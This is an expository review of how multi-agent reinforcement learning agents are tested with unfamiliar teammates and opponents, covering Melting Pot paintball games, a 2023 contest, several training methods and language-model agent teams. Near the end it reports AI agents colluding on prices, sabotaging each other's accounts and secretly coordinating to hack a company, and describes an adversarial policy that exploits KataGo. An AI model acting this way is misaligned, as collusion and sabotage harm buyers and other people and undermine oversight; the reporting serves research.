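Two maps repeat some of these tests with prey that behave differently. In *Orchard*, the prey can go north for apples or east for acorns. Most predators should guard the north against one set of prey bots, although some of those prey will go for acorns, and the east against another set that specializes in acorns. A lone focal predator has to go wherever the bot predators have left a gap. These tests come closer than paintball to showing whether an agent adapts to strangers, because the researchers change the prey and keep the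 rest of the line-up the same. A lower score against one group could still mean only that those prey are harder to catch.

In summarizing their results, Agapiou and colleagues write that in most games outside the three groups of failures, agents scored above random but had a lot of room to improve. They do not single out *Predator-Prey* or *Hidden Agenda* there. They do report a scoring fault in scenario 3 of *Random Forest*, a map with acorns but no apples and no completely safe grass. In that scenario, one focal prey joins seven bot prey. The exploiter did no better than the random agent, so the rescaled scores are as hard to interpret as most of those in *King of the Hill*.

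The main score also measures restraint unevenly, because it counts only the focal predators' returns. If five focal predators eat each other and catch fewer prey as a result, their average return falls. But a lone focal predator that eats the bot predators around it may score higher, because it has fewer rivals. To detect this, a researcher would have to record the bot predators' returns as well.

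## Tests of unfamiliar teammates and opponents from 2023 to 2026

In August 2023, the organizers of a contest at NeurIPS, a major AI conference, invited researchers to train agents for four Melting Pot games. None of the four has fixed teams, so the contest added nothing to the evidence from paintball. Between 2024 and 2026, other researchers tested agents with unfamiliar players in team games outside Melting Pot, including small battles, a target chase and a cooking game. Their results differ on whether agents need practice with varied partners.

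### The 2023 contest

AIcrowd (2023), the platform that hosted the contest, listed these games:

- *Clean Up*, the game with the orchard and the dirty river.
- *Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix: Arena*, in which eight players collect resources that stand for cooperating or defecting, and score when they meet.
- *Allelopathic Harvest*, in which sixteen players plant berries and do best if they agree on a color.
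- *Territory: Rooms*, in which nine players claim walls and can knock each other out for good.

Players in all four games have partly shared and partly conflicting interests, but nobody starts out on anybody else's side.

According to Trivedi and colleagues, the contest drew more than 600 people in over 100 teams. At first, entrants could practice on 22 public scenarios and inspect the bots. In this stage, 73 teams submitted agents. Then 23 teams spent ten days adjusting their agents using scores from 12 of the 51 hidden scenarios. For the final ranking, each team chose up to three of its submissions, and the organizers ran them for 80 episodes on all 51 hidden scenarios.

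Eight of the 23 finalists scored higher than the best algorithm from the 2022 report. However, the contest was a milder test of play with unfamiliar players than the original rules were meant to provide. Entrants could use the public scenarios however they liked, and the hidden scenarios were of the same general types. The organizers later suspected that the two sets were more alike than they had planned.

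The winning entry also did not learn its behavior; a team called Marlshmallows wrote separate rules for each game and refined them by watching the results. In *Clean Up*, their agents line up along the west wall, and after 35 steps the two closest to the water become cleaners. A cleaner goes back to picking apples if it has seen no dirt for 20 steps, or if enough other players are already in the water.

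In *Territory: Rooms*, the agents recognize each other with a secret handshake. Each starts by turning and firing its claiming beam in a fixed pattern, and treats any neighbor that does not do the same as a stranger. Agents that first meet later in the game exchange a similar signal. They also treat any player that fires the beam more than eight times as a stranger, because an agent has only eight other players to greet. The agents then avoid the strangers' line of fire and try to shoot them. High-ranking entries like this one often left the bots with low returns, a side effect that the contest score did not count.

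A paintball team could use a handshake for a more cooperative purpose. Players already recognize their teammates by color, but they could use a handshake to find out which teammates had trained with them, and use their practiced routines only with those teammates. None of the contest's games required such a signal.

Several learning-based entries also beat the 2022 scores. Two of the approaches used PopArt, the reward-scaling method that Agapiou and colleagues had credited for ACB's success. One of the top six teams, which trained its agents to maximize their combined reward, confused red with blue in *Allelopathic Harvest* and did not notice until the last day. The two leading teams did very well in a few games and badly in others, a difference that is not visible in their averages over all four games.

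### What eight submissions were good at

Trivedi and colleagues examined eight of the submissions in more detail. They labeled each hidden scenario with its game and with four tags, which recorded whether it was in resident mode, was in visitor mode, called for defense or called for flexibility. They then fitted a model that gives each submission an ability for each label, and compares it with what the scenario demands. Leaving out a noise term, the model is

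predicted score = σ(a₁ − d₁) × σ(a₂ − d₂) × …

Here a is an ability, d is the matching demand, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns the difference a − d into a number between 0 and 1. If an ability exceeds the demand by 2 on one label and equals it on another, the predicted score is 0.88 × 0.5 = 0.44. Because the factors multiply, a submission that is good at visiting can still score low if it plays the game itself badly.

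The researchers checked the predictions on a tenth of the scenarios, or about five per submission. The eight published errors average 0.026, compared with 0.055 for a forecast that repeats each submission's average score. (The paper's table lists 0.042 as the average for that forecast, which doesn't match the table's rows.) A second model, which is harder to interpret, had a lower error of about 0.013. It relied most on whether the scenario was in visitor mode and whether the game was *Clean Up* or *Territory: Rooms*.

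The winner had high ability as a visitor, in defense and in flexibility, but its ability in the prisoner's dilemma game was among the lowest. An entry that was weak at nearly everything else was the best of the eight at *Allelopathic Harvest*. Success with unfamiliar players depended heavily on the game, so these results are a poor guide to how the same methods would do in paintball.

### MRDG: looking up what similar players did

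MRDG (Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation) is a training method aimed at both unfamiliar teammates and unfamiliar opponents. In *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025) use it to train a single agent among players whose policies come from a growing pool. After each training episode, the other players' current policies go into the pool, and the next episode can draw a new mixture from it.

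The learner also keeps a memory of what other players saw and did. When it has to act, it works as follows:

1. For each other player, it finds the remembered situations that look most like its own current one.
2. It takes the player's most common action in those situations as a guess about what that player will do.
3. It adds a code for the player's position on the team, so that it does not mix up the guesses.
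4. It passes the guesses to a second network, which sets the weights in the first two layers of the learner's own policy network.

The last step lets the learner change how it makes decisions depending on the players around it. Another component translates what the other players saw into the learner's point of view, because two players on opposite sides of a wall would otherwise have little experience in common.

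The researchers tested MRDG on one scenario from each of six Melting Pot games, none of them a paintball game. They compared it with three earlier methods, of which RPM did best in all six games. RPM also stores policies from different stages of training and draws on them for practice. The table gives the mean return and standard deviation over four training runs:

| Game | MRDG | RPM | Gain in the mean |
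|---|---|---|---|
| *Chicken* | 34 ± 7 | 27 ± 5 | 26% |
| *Clean Up* | 233 ± 29 | 152 ± 43 | 53% |
| *Pure Coordination* | 0.75 ± 0.06 | 0.66 ± 0.13 | 14% |
| *Prisoner's Dilemma* | 12.3 ± 0.56 | 9.8 ± 1.37 | 26% |
| *Rationalizable Coordination* | 2.06 ± 0.25 | 1.65 ± 0.38 | 25% |
| *Stag Hunt* | 14.6 ± 1.3 | 13.7 ± 2.2 | 7% |

MRDG had the highest mean in every game, but in *Stag Hunt* its lead was smaller than the variation between runs. Removing any one component in that game lowered the score to between 7.0 and 10.8, below RPM's. MRDG evidently depends on its components working together, so these results don't show that adding any one of them to another method would help.

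The six games have no fixed teams either. The closest test to paintball was in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of small battles in which each agent controls one unit, such as a soldier. The learner trained in battles of three soldiers against three and eight against eight, then fought in a team of five against six. MRDG won 76 percent of these battles, compared with 58 percent for the best earlier method and 41 percent for RPM. But the new battle changed both the teammates' behavior and the size of each side, so we can't tell from the win rate how much of the difficulty came from unfamiliar teammates.

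MRDG also led in the ring-shaped *Overcooked* kitchen, where Carroll and colleagues' self-play agents had kept colliding with people. It scored 205 after training only in four other kitchens, compared with 155 to 162 for the earlier methods.

### Rotating partners in a target chase

*IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team* (LeRoy and Kolb, December 2025) found no clear evidence that changing training partners in every game helps agents cope with strangers. This change should help if agents struggle with strangers because their training partners are too predictable.

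Their game has two drones and two observers. The drones chase moving targets but can't see far. When an observer spots a target, nearby drones can see it too. The drones use up power as they move, and they recharge by catching targets.

LeRoy and Kolb trained one set of agents with IPPO, or independent PPO, in which each agent learns its own policy using PPO, a widely used learning algorithm. They trained a second set with rotating partners. For each place on the team, they kept three policies, each learning with a different algorithm, one of them PPO, and picked one at random in each episode. They trained this set for three times as long so that each policy got about as much practice as an IPPO agent. In a third set, both drones shared one PPO policy and both observers shared another.

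In each test episode, the researchers replaced a randomly chosen team member with an agent that had trained separately using DDQN, an algorithm none of the others had used.

| Training method | Usual teammates | One new teammate |
|---|---|---|
| Shared PPO | −4.20 ± 24.71 | 6.00 ± 35.93 |
| IPPO | 125.06 ± 141.62 | 129.38 ± 153.70 |
| Rotating partners | 153.38 ± 157.39 | 174.52 ± 180.29 |

The IPPO agents did no worse with the newcomer, whereas Hu and colleagues' self-play agents in Hanabi did worse with unfamiliar partners. The shared PPO agents never learned the game, so their scores are not evidence of how learned teamwork fares with unfamiliar players.

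Agents with rotating partners scored about 45 points more than IPPO agents when the newcomer joined, a lead of 35 percent. LeRoy and Kolb judged this difference not statistically significant because the spreads are large and overlap. They did not report a formal test, though, and overlapping spreads are not enough to settle the question. If the spreads describe the variation between single episodes, the averages become more precise as the number of episodes grows. A gap of 45.14 reaches the usual threshold when

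1.96 × √((153.70² + 180.29²)/n) = 45.14

which gives n ≈ 106 independent episodes for each method. Even then, another training run might give a different result. The study is therefore better evidence that IPPO agents can work with this particular newcomer than that varied partners don't help.

LeRoy and Kolb suggest that IPPO agents don't come to rely on each other's habits because their partners keep changing as they learn. This can't be the whole explanation, because the laser tag players in Lanctot and colleagues' experiments also learned alongside changing partners and still lost much of their score with players they hadn't trained with.

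The game may matter more. An observer that finds a target helps any nearby drone, whatever that drone's habits, and a drone can chase what it sees without agreeing on anything with its teammates. This would make the game less like the corridor example and more like Lanctot and colleagues' apple-collecting game, where unfamiliar partners barely reduced performance. Three of the four agents were also familiar to each other in every test.

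### One newcomer in a StarCraft team

*MetaMind* (Wang, Shelim and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test in the StarCraft battles and found that the choice of method made a large difference. It trained a population of agents for each of eight battle maps, then randomly replaced one member of a trained team with another agent from the population. The rest of the team and the battle stayed the same. Melting Pot's paintball games have no line-up like this.

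A MetaMind agent has a world model, a learned simulator in which it tries out sequences of actions before choosing one. It also learns to infer the goals and beliefs behind its own past actions. "Beliefs" here means a list of numbers that summarizes what an agent has observed. The agent can check its inferences, because the inferred goals and beliefs should lead back to the actions it took.

The agent then applies the same reasoning to its teammates. For example, if a teammate retreats after being hit, the agent estimates what goal would have made it retreat and uses that estimate to predict the teammate's next moves. It combines its estimates for all the teammates into one summary, which it uses to plan. The agents don't send each other messages.

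MetaMind also observes a short run of the newcomer's actions, predicts what should come next and corrects its backward reasoning when the prediction is wrong. Melting Pot doesn't allow such learning during a test.

Averaged over the eight maps, MetaMind's median win rate with a newcomer was 62.7 percent. MARIE, an earlier method whose agents share information during training, reached 25.9 percent. The gap was about as large in weaker runs, with 25th-percentile win rates of 59.4 percent for MetaMind and 23.0 percent for MARIE.

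General skill probably doesn't explain the gap. With their usual teammates, MetaMind won an average of 83 percent of games on the 13 maps tested, and MARIE won 81 percent. The largest difference on any map was 8 percentage points, while the average difference after the swap was 37. The two sets of maps are not identical, so these figures show only roughly how far each method's win rate fell, but MARIE's clearly fell far more.

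The researchers designed the brief adjustment specifically for MetaMind, so part of its lead may come from the extra learning rather than a better understanding of teammates. The newcomer had also trained on the same map as the team it joined. A teammate that had learned from a different reward, like the spawn-camping bots in *King of the Hill*, might be harder to understand, because an agent that interprets others by analogy with itself assumes they act for similar reasons.

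### Working out what kind of cook the partner is

In November 2025, *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* introduced TALENTS, a method that adapts to a new partner during a single game without further training. The paper tested it in a harder version of *Overcooked* with two recipes, time limits on orders and bonuses for fast delivery.

To train TALENTS, the researchers first record many games between a varied population of agents. They train a network to compress each stretch of play into a short list of numbers and to predict the player's next actions from that list. They then sort the lists into clusters, each representing one style of cooking. Finally, they train a cooperating agent with artificial partners generated from the clusters, and give it the partner's cluster in each episode.

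With a real partner, the agent has to work out the cluster for itself. Every cluster makes a prediction about the partner's next action, and the agent shifts its weight towards those that predict well:

new weight of cluster c ∝ old weight × e^(−η × loss)

The loss is −log p, where p is the probability that cluster c assigned to the action the partner took. η controls how quickly the weights change. After scaling the weights to sum to one, the agent keeps a fraction 1 − α of each and divides the remaining α equally among all K clusters.

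Suppose two clusters have equal weights, η is 1 and α is 0.1. The partner fetches a dish, which had a probability of 0.8 under the first cluster and 0.2 under the second. The weights become 0.8 and 0.2, and sharing then changes them to 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.05 = 0.77 and 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.05 = 0.23. The agent now acts as it learned to with partners from the first cluster.

The sharing step keeps every weight in this example at or above 0.05, so the agent can adjust the weights quickly if its partner starts to play differently. The researchers tested this by switching partners halfway through a game. Without the sharing step, TALENTS failed to recognize the change and earned less in the second half.

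They also tested TALENTS with 12 held-out partners, each of which had learned to prefer certain tasks. They compared it with two other agents that had practiced with the same populations. One was GAMMA, which also trains with generated partners but does not sort them into types. The other, a plain cooperator, simply learned to play well with the population. These are the average scores when the practice population consisted of agents with preferences of their own:

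| Kitchen | TALENTS | GAMMA | Plain cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 842 | 574 | 470 |
| Hallway | 643 | 513 | 454 |
| Ring | 648 | 388 | 640 |
| Forced coordination | 57 | 48 | 79 |

TALENTS did best in the first two kitchens, but its lead over the plain cooperator in the ring kitchen was well within the margin of error. The plain cooperator had scored only 289 there when it practiced instead with self-play agents at several stages of training. In that kitchen, better-chosen practice partners helped the plain cooperator about as much as identifying its partner's style would have.

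In the forced coordination kitchen, neither cook can finish a dish alone. The plain cooperator did best there with all three practice populations. The researchers suggest that TALENTS spent too much of its practice in this kitchen with unhelpful partners. If the partner never passes the onions, the agent earns nothing and learns little about cooking. The *Capture the Flag* agents in Melting Pot probably had the same problem.

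The researchers then recruited 119 people online. Each person played three four-minute rounds in one of three kitchens, with a different type of agent in each round. The researchers slowed the agents to human speed to make the game fair. Teams with TALENTS scored significantly higher than teams with either of the other agents (F(2,166) = 5.76, p = .003). People also rated TALENTS higher than the plain cooperator on trust and on how smoothly the team worked.

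TALENTS had not trained on any recordings of people, so these results suggest that a varied population of artificial partners can prepare an agent for human ones. The researchers acknowledge that the agent can adapt only to partners whose style resembles something in its training data.

### Why the findings differ

The three team studies changed different things about the co-players, and gave the agents different chances to respond:

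| Study | New co-players | How the trained agents could respond |
|---|---|---|
| LeRoy and Kolb | One of four teammates, trained with a different algorithm | Only with their fixed policies |
| MetaMind | One member of a StarCraft team, trained on the same map | By inferring goals, after a brief adjustment |
| TALENTS | The only partner, either a bot with its own preferences or a person | By choosing among learned styles during the game |

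The studies also used different baselines. LeRoy and Kolb compared varied practice with self-play. In the TALENTS study, every agent had practiced with a varied population, so the comparison tested whether recognizing the partner's style added anything. MetaMind's main baseline had no method for interpreting a new teammate. A large gain over that baseline is therefore consistent with an uncertain gain over IPPO.

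The amount of coordination a game requires probably matters too. A cook who misjudges its partner in a narrow kitchen can block both of them, and replacing one StarCraft soldier was enough to lose many battles. In the target chase, the team's score did not fall when a stranger joined, so there was no loss for a training method to reduce. For paintball, the results suggest that researchers should measure how much unfamiliar teammates reduce a competent team's performance before deciding that it needs a special training method.

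None of the three studies varied the opponents. The target chase and the kitchens have no opponents, and the StarCraft battles stayed the same when the teammate changed.

### Several trained agents among several strangers

Most research on ad hoc teamwork puts one trained agent into a team of strangers. In *N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork*, Wang, Durugkar and colleagues (2024) studied teams in which several trained agents join several strangers. Co-author Peter Stone had helped pose the original ad hoc teamwork challenge in 2010. The paper uses the example of self-driving cars, as Leibo and colleagues did.

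In their formulation, a team has M places. At the start of each episode, a random procedure decides how many places, N, go to trained agents and which strangers fill the rest. The aim is to find policies that earn the highest average team reward over all these draws. The problem becomes ordinary ad hoc teamwork if N is always 1 and ordinary team training if N always equals M. The researchers assume that the strangers are not trying to make the team fail.

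A small game shows why training one good visitor and copying it isn't enough. Three players each choose 0 or 1, and the team wins if exactly one of them chooses 1. Each stranger chooses 1 with probability 1/3.

Suppose one trained agent joins two strangers and chooses 1 with probability p. The team wins if the agent chooses 1 and both strangers choose 0, or if the agent chooses 0 and exactly one stranger chooses 1:

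p × (2/3)² + (1 − p) × 2 × (1/3) × (2/3) = 4/9

The value of p makes no difference, so training could settle on anything, including always choosing 1.

Now two copies of this agent join one stranger. If both always choose 1, the team never wins. If each independently chooses 1 with probability p, the chance of winning is (1 − p)(1 + 3p)/3, which is highest at p = 1/3 and again gives 4/9. The team does better when the two trained agents take different roles. If one always chooses 0 and the other always chooses 1, the team wins whenever the stranger chooses 0, which happens 2/3 of the time.

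This solution would fail under Melting Pot's rule for choosing agents. If researchers filled each of the two places by drawing independently from a population of one "always 0" agent and one "always 1" agent, they would get one of each only half the time. The chance of winning would then be 1/2 × 2/3 + 1/4 × 1/3 + 1/4 × 0 = 5/12, slightly less than the 4/9 that two identical flexible agents can achieve.

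The researchers' own method, POAM, gives all the trained agents the same network. Each agent summarizes its teammates' behavior as a list of numbers, based on what it has seen and done so far. During training, the network has to predict what the teammates see and do using this summary, which trains it to include useful information about them. The agent bases its actions on the summary and its own view of the game. The part of the network that estimates how well the team is doing also learns from the strangers' experience, since they already play competently when training begins.

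The researchers trained teams with five different algorithms to get a varied set of unfamiliar players. They confirmed that the teams had learned incompatible habits, even when separate teams were trained with the same algorithm. This supports, but does not prove, the idea that the default V-MPO bots in *King of the Hill* could have been unfamiliar to the V-MPO agents.

In StarCraft battles and simpler games, POAM usually learned faster and scored higher than methods designed for whole teams or for a single agent joining a team. It also coped better with teammates unlike any it had trained with. *Shapley Machine* (2025) applies game theory to the same problem. It describes two difficulties for such agents: unknown types of teammates and a changing number of them.

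### Paintbot: teams split between two entrants

A current contest comes close to combining this problem with a paintball game. Softmax, a platform on which AI programs compete in leagues, runs a game called Paintbot in which players steal a heart from the enemy's base and carry it home. Four entrants' policies take part in each episode, in one of three formats:

| Format | Teams | Who controls a team |
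|---|---|---|
| 2v2 | 2 | Two entrants' policies, with four players each |
| 4ffa | 4 | One entrant's policy, with four players |
| 4ffa8 | 4 | One entrant's policy, with eight players |

Only the 2v2 format tests teamwork with unfamiliar teammates. In it, four players that share a policy join four from another entrant and play against a team that two other entrants control. Melting Pot's paintball games never divide a team this way.

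Players in Paintbot can't see teammates in the fog unless they look at them, but they can shout messages of up to ten characters to anyone nearby. Two entrants who have never agreed on a code may not understand each other's shouts, much as Hu and colleagues' Hanabi agents misread each other's hints. In the other two formats, everyone on a team runs the same policy, so an entrant that did well there but badly in 2v2 might be relying on its own conventions. The comparison would be rough, since the number of opposing teams also changes. Paintbot also randomizes the terrain in every format, whereas Melting Pot avoids changing the surroundings along with the players.

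Softmax's *Participate in paintbot-pw*, a guide to a league with a name similar to Paintbot's, encourages entrants to request practice matches against top-ranked or random policies from the league before they submit. They can then study the replays, change one thing and try again. If Paintbot works the same way, an entrant could learn how its likely teammates and opponents play. A high rank would then show that a policy suits the current league, but not necessarily that it could play well on any team.

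### Teams of language models

Agents built on language models can read the rules and discuss a plan in ordinary words, so they may need less practice together than the agents in Melting Pot. *AgentWorld* (Shu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), published in September 2026, tests such teams in an online role-playing game. It has 100 tasks written by people and 100 variants written by a language model. Each task requires 3 to 20 agents with different skills and equipment. In one, miners dig up ore and coal, a smelter turns them into iron bars, and smiths make weapons from the bars. The agents take turns over 25 to 55 rounds and can coordinate only by chat.

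The researchers mainly tested four smaller models from 2025, which were not among the strongest available when the test appeared. Gemini 3 Flash completed 52 percent of the human-written tasks, compared with 45 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 percent for GPT-5 Mini and 20 percent for DeepSeek R1-70B.

They also measured what share of a team's actions contributed to its success, by tracing back from the final action to the earlier ones that made it possible. Gemini averaged 32 percent when failed tasks were counted as 0, and about 61 percent on the tasks it completed.

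Gemini succeeded much less often without chat, at only 22.9 percent. Giving the agents a plan written by people, but still no chat, lowered the rate to 17.6 percent, apparently because they could not repair the plan when something went wrong. A single agent with all the roles and equipment succeeded 28.6 percent of the time. When agents could chat, their most common communication error was repeating old information or asking about something already finished, such as requesting sticks for a staff that another agent had already made.

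AgentWorld varies the task, roles and team size, but not how familiar the teammates are, and it has no rival team. The researchers report results separately for each model, so every team apparently consists of copies of one model. This resembles Melting Pot's universalization test, except that the copies have different roles. Copies are likely to phrase requests and divide work in similar ways, which may help them cooperate.

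*Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (June 2026) tested 13 language models in teams of identical models, then combined different models in one team. It also compared the language models with agents trained by reinforcement learning and with a team of people. The language models received the rules of the game but no training in it, so each model in a mixed team had to work with partners it had never practiced with.

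## What the team scores leave unmeasured

Melting Pot's main score counts only what the trained agents earn. In a team game, it can show that they beat the other side, but not how they treated their opponents or whether they would have helped their teammates if helping had reduced their own reward. The score also depends on which teammates and opponents the researchers chose for the tests. These teammates and opponents did not include people, for example, or agents trained to look for an opponent's weaknesses.

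### How the bots fare

Leibo and colleagues suggested two secondary measures of what happens to the bots, because they thought the agents' effect on the bots might indicate how the agents would affect people. For example, agents could earn a high main score by taking food that the bots need, and that score would not show the harm to the bots.

The first measure is the bots' average return, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1 like the main score. The second is the equality of their returns:

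Q = 1 − (Σᵢ Σⱼ |rᵢ⁺ − rⱼ⁺|) / (2m × Σᵢ rᵢ⁺)

Here m is the number of bots, and rᵢ⁺ is the return of bot i, or 0 if that return is negative. The double sum adds the differences between all pairs of bots, counting each pair twice. The fraction is the Gini coefficient, a common measure of income inequality.

Suppose four bots earn 6, 2, 0 and −4. Their average return is 1. For the equality measure, the −4 becomes 0, so the four numbers are 6, 2, 0 and 0, which add up to 8. The differences between the six pairs are 4, 6, 6, 2, 2 and 0. These add up to 20, or 40 with each pair counted twice, so

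Q = 1 − 40/(2 × 4 × 8) = 0.375

The result would be the same if the last bot had lost 400 points instead of 4, so researchers need to look at both measures.

Leibo and colleagues write that Q is 0 when only one bot has a positive return, but their formula gives 1/m, or 0.25 for four bots. If no bot has a positive return, the formula divides 0 by 0, so Q is undefined.

In other Melting Pot games, these measures showed effects that the main score misses. The bots earned more on average when they played with prosocial agents, which were trained to maximize everyone's reward. In *Chicken in the Matrix*, an aggressive player earns 5 points from a player who yields, but nothing from another aggressive player. Prosocial agents greatly increased the bots' average return in this game, but made their returns slightly less equal. The researchers think this was because only some of the bots found a prosocial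 agent to exploit.

Leibo and colleagues left zero-sum games out of both measures because the agents' effect on the bots in those games is negative by definition. This is true when four focal agents play against four bots. The bots' average return is then the focal score with its sign reversed, so it adds no information.

When a lone focal agent joins seven bots, three of them are on its side and gain whenever it does. If each member of its team earns R, the bots' average return is

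(3R − 4R)/7 = −R/7

For instance, the V-MPO agent of 2021 earned 402.4 points among the A3C zap bots in *King of the Hill*. The bots' average return was therefore about −57, even though three of them had earned 402.4 each. The equality measure is no more useful here, since it equals 3/7 if the lone agent's team wins and 4/7 if it loses, whatever the margin. Leaving these games out was reasonable because both measures would have added nothing to the match result.

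Agapiou and colleagues say they kept the main score simple because they wanted one clear measure for comparing algorithms across the whole suite. Many sensible alternatives fail in some of the games, as the total reward of all players does in paintball. This is a good reason for a simple main score, but a secondary measure doesn't have to work in every game, so researchers could design one just for the team games.

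### Harm that winning doesn't require

Two teams, in separate games of *King of the Hill*, could each hold the hill for 700 frames while their opponents hold it for 200. The first team stays near the hill and zaps opponents 40 times as they try to retake it. The second zaps opponents 160 times, including 120 times in the opponents' own base, where they can barely move before they are out of the game again. Both teams score 500, although the second is much harder on its opponents.

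The zaps in the base may have helped the second team win, since players who are out of the game can't repaint the hill. A useful measure would have to separate the zaps that helped from the ones that made no difference.

Melting Pot's software already records much of what researchers would need. It can log which players were involved in an event and where it happened. It can also detect whether a team controlled the hill when one of its players zapped an opponent, since the "zap while in control" reward depends on this. A simple first measure would be the number of zaps a team makes far from the hill while controlling it.

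Researchers could test whether those zaps were useful by replaying the match-up many times under a rule that the beam has no effect inside the rival's base. If the team's average return fell, at least some of the zaps there had helped it win, and if the return stayed the same, they probably had not. The comparison would be imperfect because the agents never trained under the changed rule.

In *Capture the Flag*, researchers could start by measuring the share of zaps that hit an opponent who was neither carrying a flag nor near one. The software already treats zapping a flag carrier as a separate event.

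A high count would be useful to know about if someone planned to use the agent around people, even though it would not show that the agent wanted to hurt anyone. Zapping is part of paintball, as tackling is part of soccer, and the zapped bots soon return to play. Training may have taught the agent to fire at every opponent it sees, because this usually helps, but not to stop when it doesn't.

### What the rules leave no room for

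A player's beam can't hurt its teammates, so an agent can't betray a teammate by shooting it or choose to spare one. It can still let its team down, for example by wandering off or leaving an entrance unguarded, but the score doesn't show whether it did this on purpose or just played badly.

The team scores don't show whether an agent will give up some of its own reward for a partner, because all four players on a team receive the same reward. An agent that tries to maximize only its own return would therefore choose the same actions as one that tries to maximize the whole team's. Testing for this sacrifice requires a game in which a player can gain by defecting against a cooperative partner. In *Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix*, for example, two players who cooperate earn 3 points each, but a player who defects against a cooperator earns 4.

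Under the paintball rules, a truce also cannot benefit both teams. If both stayed away from the hill, each would score 0, the same as two equally strong teams would average by fighting. A stronger team would average more by fighting. In *Territory: Rooms*, by contrast, players who keep to their own rooms can all do well, while fighting permanently destroys resources.

A player also never has to decide whose side it is on. Its team color stays the same for the whole episode, and although the teams changed between training games, the agents didn't choose them. A player can't leave a team that is treating its opponents badly, or join the weaker side to make the game fairer.

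Finally, every player in the paintball game belongs to one of the two teams, so the scores can't measure harm to bystanders. In the self-driving car example, a group of cars might coordinate smoothly while making the road more dangerous for cyclists. Harm to outsiders is a practical concern with current AI agents. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a case in which OpenAI agents secretly coordinated to hack another company.

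Experiments with language models have begun to show what such groups do under looser rules. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) tested groups of agents built on the company's Claude models. In one experiment, three to eight agents sold the same product, and each tried to maximize its own profit. When they had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without direct communication, they still used a public list to match each other's prices to the penny. In another experiment, three copies of a model were each told to rewrite the same program in a different language, and at first none knew about the others. They disabled each other's accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down each other's work. With Mythos 5, 98 percent of runs ended in a truce, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6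 ended by force or were never settled. Anthropic recorded how the conflicts ended and how long they lasted, but did not report how much the higher prices would have cost buyers or how the sabotage would have affected people who relied on the program.

A score like Melting Pot's would not have revealed the problem in the pricing experiment. If the sellers were the focal agents, their average return would rise as they colluded, and the score would leave out the buyers' losses because the buyers weren't players.

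Agapiou and colleagues note that most of Melting Pot's tests have mixed motives, meaning that players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. The suite includes purely competitive and purely cooperative games, they say, mainly because researchers often study them. The first paper's guide to the skills each game may require lists trust, reciprocity and deception for several other games, but not for paintball. It would therefore be unfair to criticize the whole suite for what two of its games leave out. But most of the mixed-motive games have no fixed teams, so they can't show how an agent weighs loyalty to its team against harm to others.

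The paintball scores therefore measure how well an agent plays for its assigned side, but not whom it would help if it could choose.

### Who is missing from the line-ups

None of the tests includes people, although the suite's original aims allowed for them. People would be hard to include in a standard benchmark because researchers need to repeat each test many times under the same conditions, and people tire and learn between games.

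People also adapt in ways the bots don't. In Carroll and colleagues' cooking experiment, some players worked out an agent's habits and adjusted to them. A human teammate might therefore make a paintball agent look better than a bot would, while a human opponent might find a weakness and exploit it for the rest of the game. Jaderberg and colleagues' earlier tests with people show that this is possible in team games.

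The agents can't talk, either. Leibo and colleagues say that communication and language make up the largest area of existing research they left out, and that others could add it later. A paintball agent can learn something from where its teammates go and what they paint, but it can't ask a stranger to guard the left entrance. Paintbot lets players shout short messages. The tests therefore provide little evidence about teammates who could agree on a plan before they start.

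No paintball test puts two trained agents and two strangers on the same team, although N-agent ad hoc teamwork and Paintbot's 2v2 format both mix several players from each group on a team. Such a test would show whether the two trained agents keep using routines that their new teammates don't understand.

Testing a team of two V-MPO agents and two default bots would also help researchers interpret the existing scores. In *King of the Hill*, the lone V-MPO agent of 2021 scored lower among default bots than the result for four V-MPO agents would suggest. If the agents' habits clash with the bots', the evenly mixed team might do worse still, because it has the most pairs of unfamiliar teammates. A return close to 0 would suggest that the lone agent's low score had another cause.

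Neither paintball game has more than three kinds of bots, either, so a good score could mean that an agent is flexible or that its style happens to suit those bots. The 2023 contest had about 13 hidden tests per game, so it is possible to make more.

The researchers' quality control makes the tests more predictable, but it also excludes some kinds of teammates a player might meet in pick-up soccer, such as a beginner or someone who has misunderstood the rules. An agent's team score alongside three competent bots doesn't show whether it could cover for a teammate who keeps leaving the hill undefended.

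### Opponents trained to find a weakness

Every paintball opponent learned to play well, or at least to zap well, against a variety of players, but none trained specifically to beat the agents under test. Research on the board game Go shows that such targeted training can make a big difference, even against a program that can normally beat any human player.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned through self-play and searches ahead before each move. Researchers measure this search in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines.

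The researchers trained an attacking program against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker learned only from its own moves, so its training did not push it to imitate KataGo. It could use KataGo's neural network to predict KataGo's replies, but had no access to the network's internal settings. An untrained attacker would have lost every game against the finished program, so it started against an early, weaker version and moved on to stronger ones as it improved.

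The first attacker won 99.9 percent of its games against KataGo playing without search by tricking it into passing too early. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from making this mistake, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games. A new attacker trained against the protected version exploited a different weakness by luring KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounding and capturing it. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at over 99 percent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

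This second attacker won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. The attacker still won 72 percent of 50 games when KataGo used 10 million visits per move. Training the attacker took about 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo. Yet the attacker was a poor Go player and lost to amateurs.

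A Go expert on the research team then learned the trick by studying the attacker's games. Without computer help, the expert won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. This suggests a human opponent could find and exploit a weakness that tests against ordinary players would miss.

The result also limits Carroll and colleagues' argument that self-play is safer in competitive games. That argument depends on the agent having learned to play safely against any opponent, but KataGo had only learned to beat opponents who play much as it does. Those opponents rarely built the large rings that the attacker exploited.

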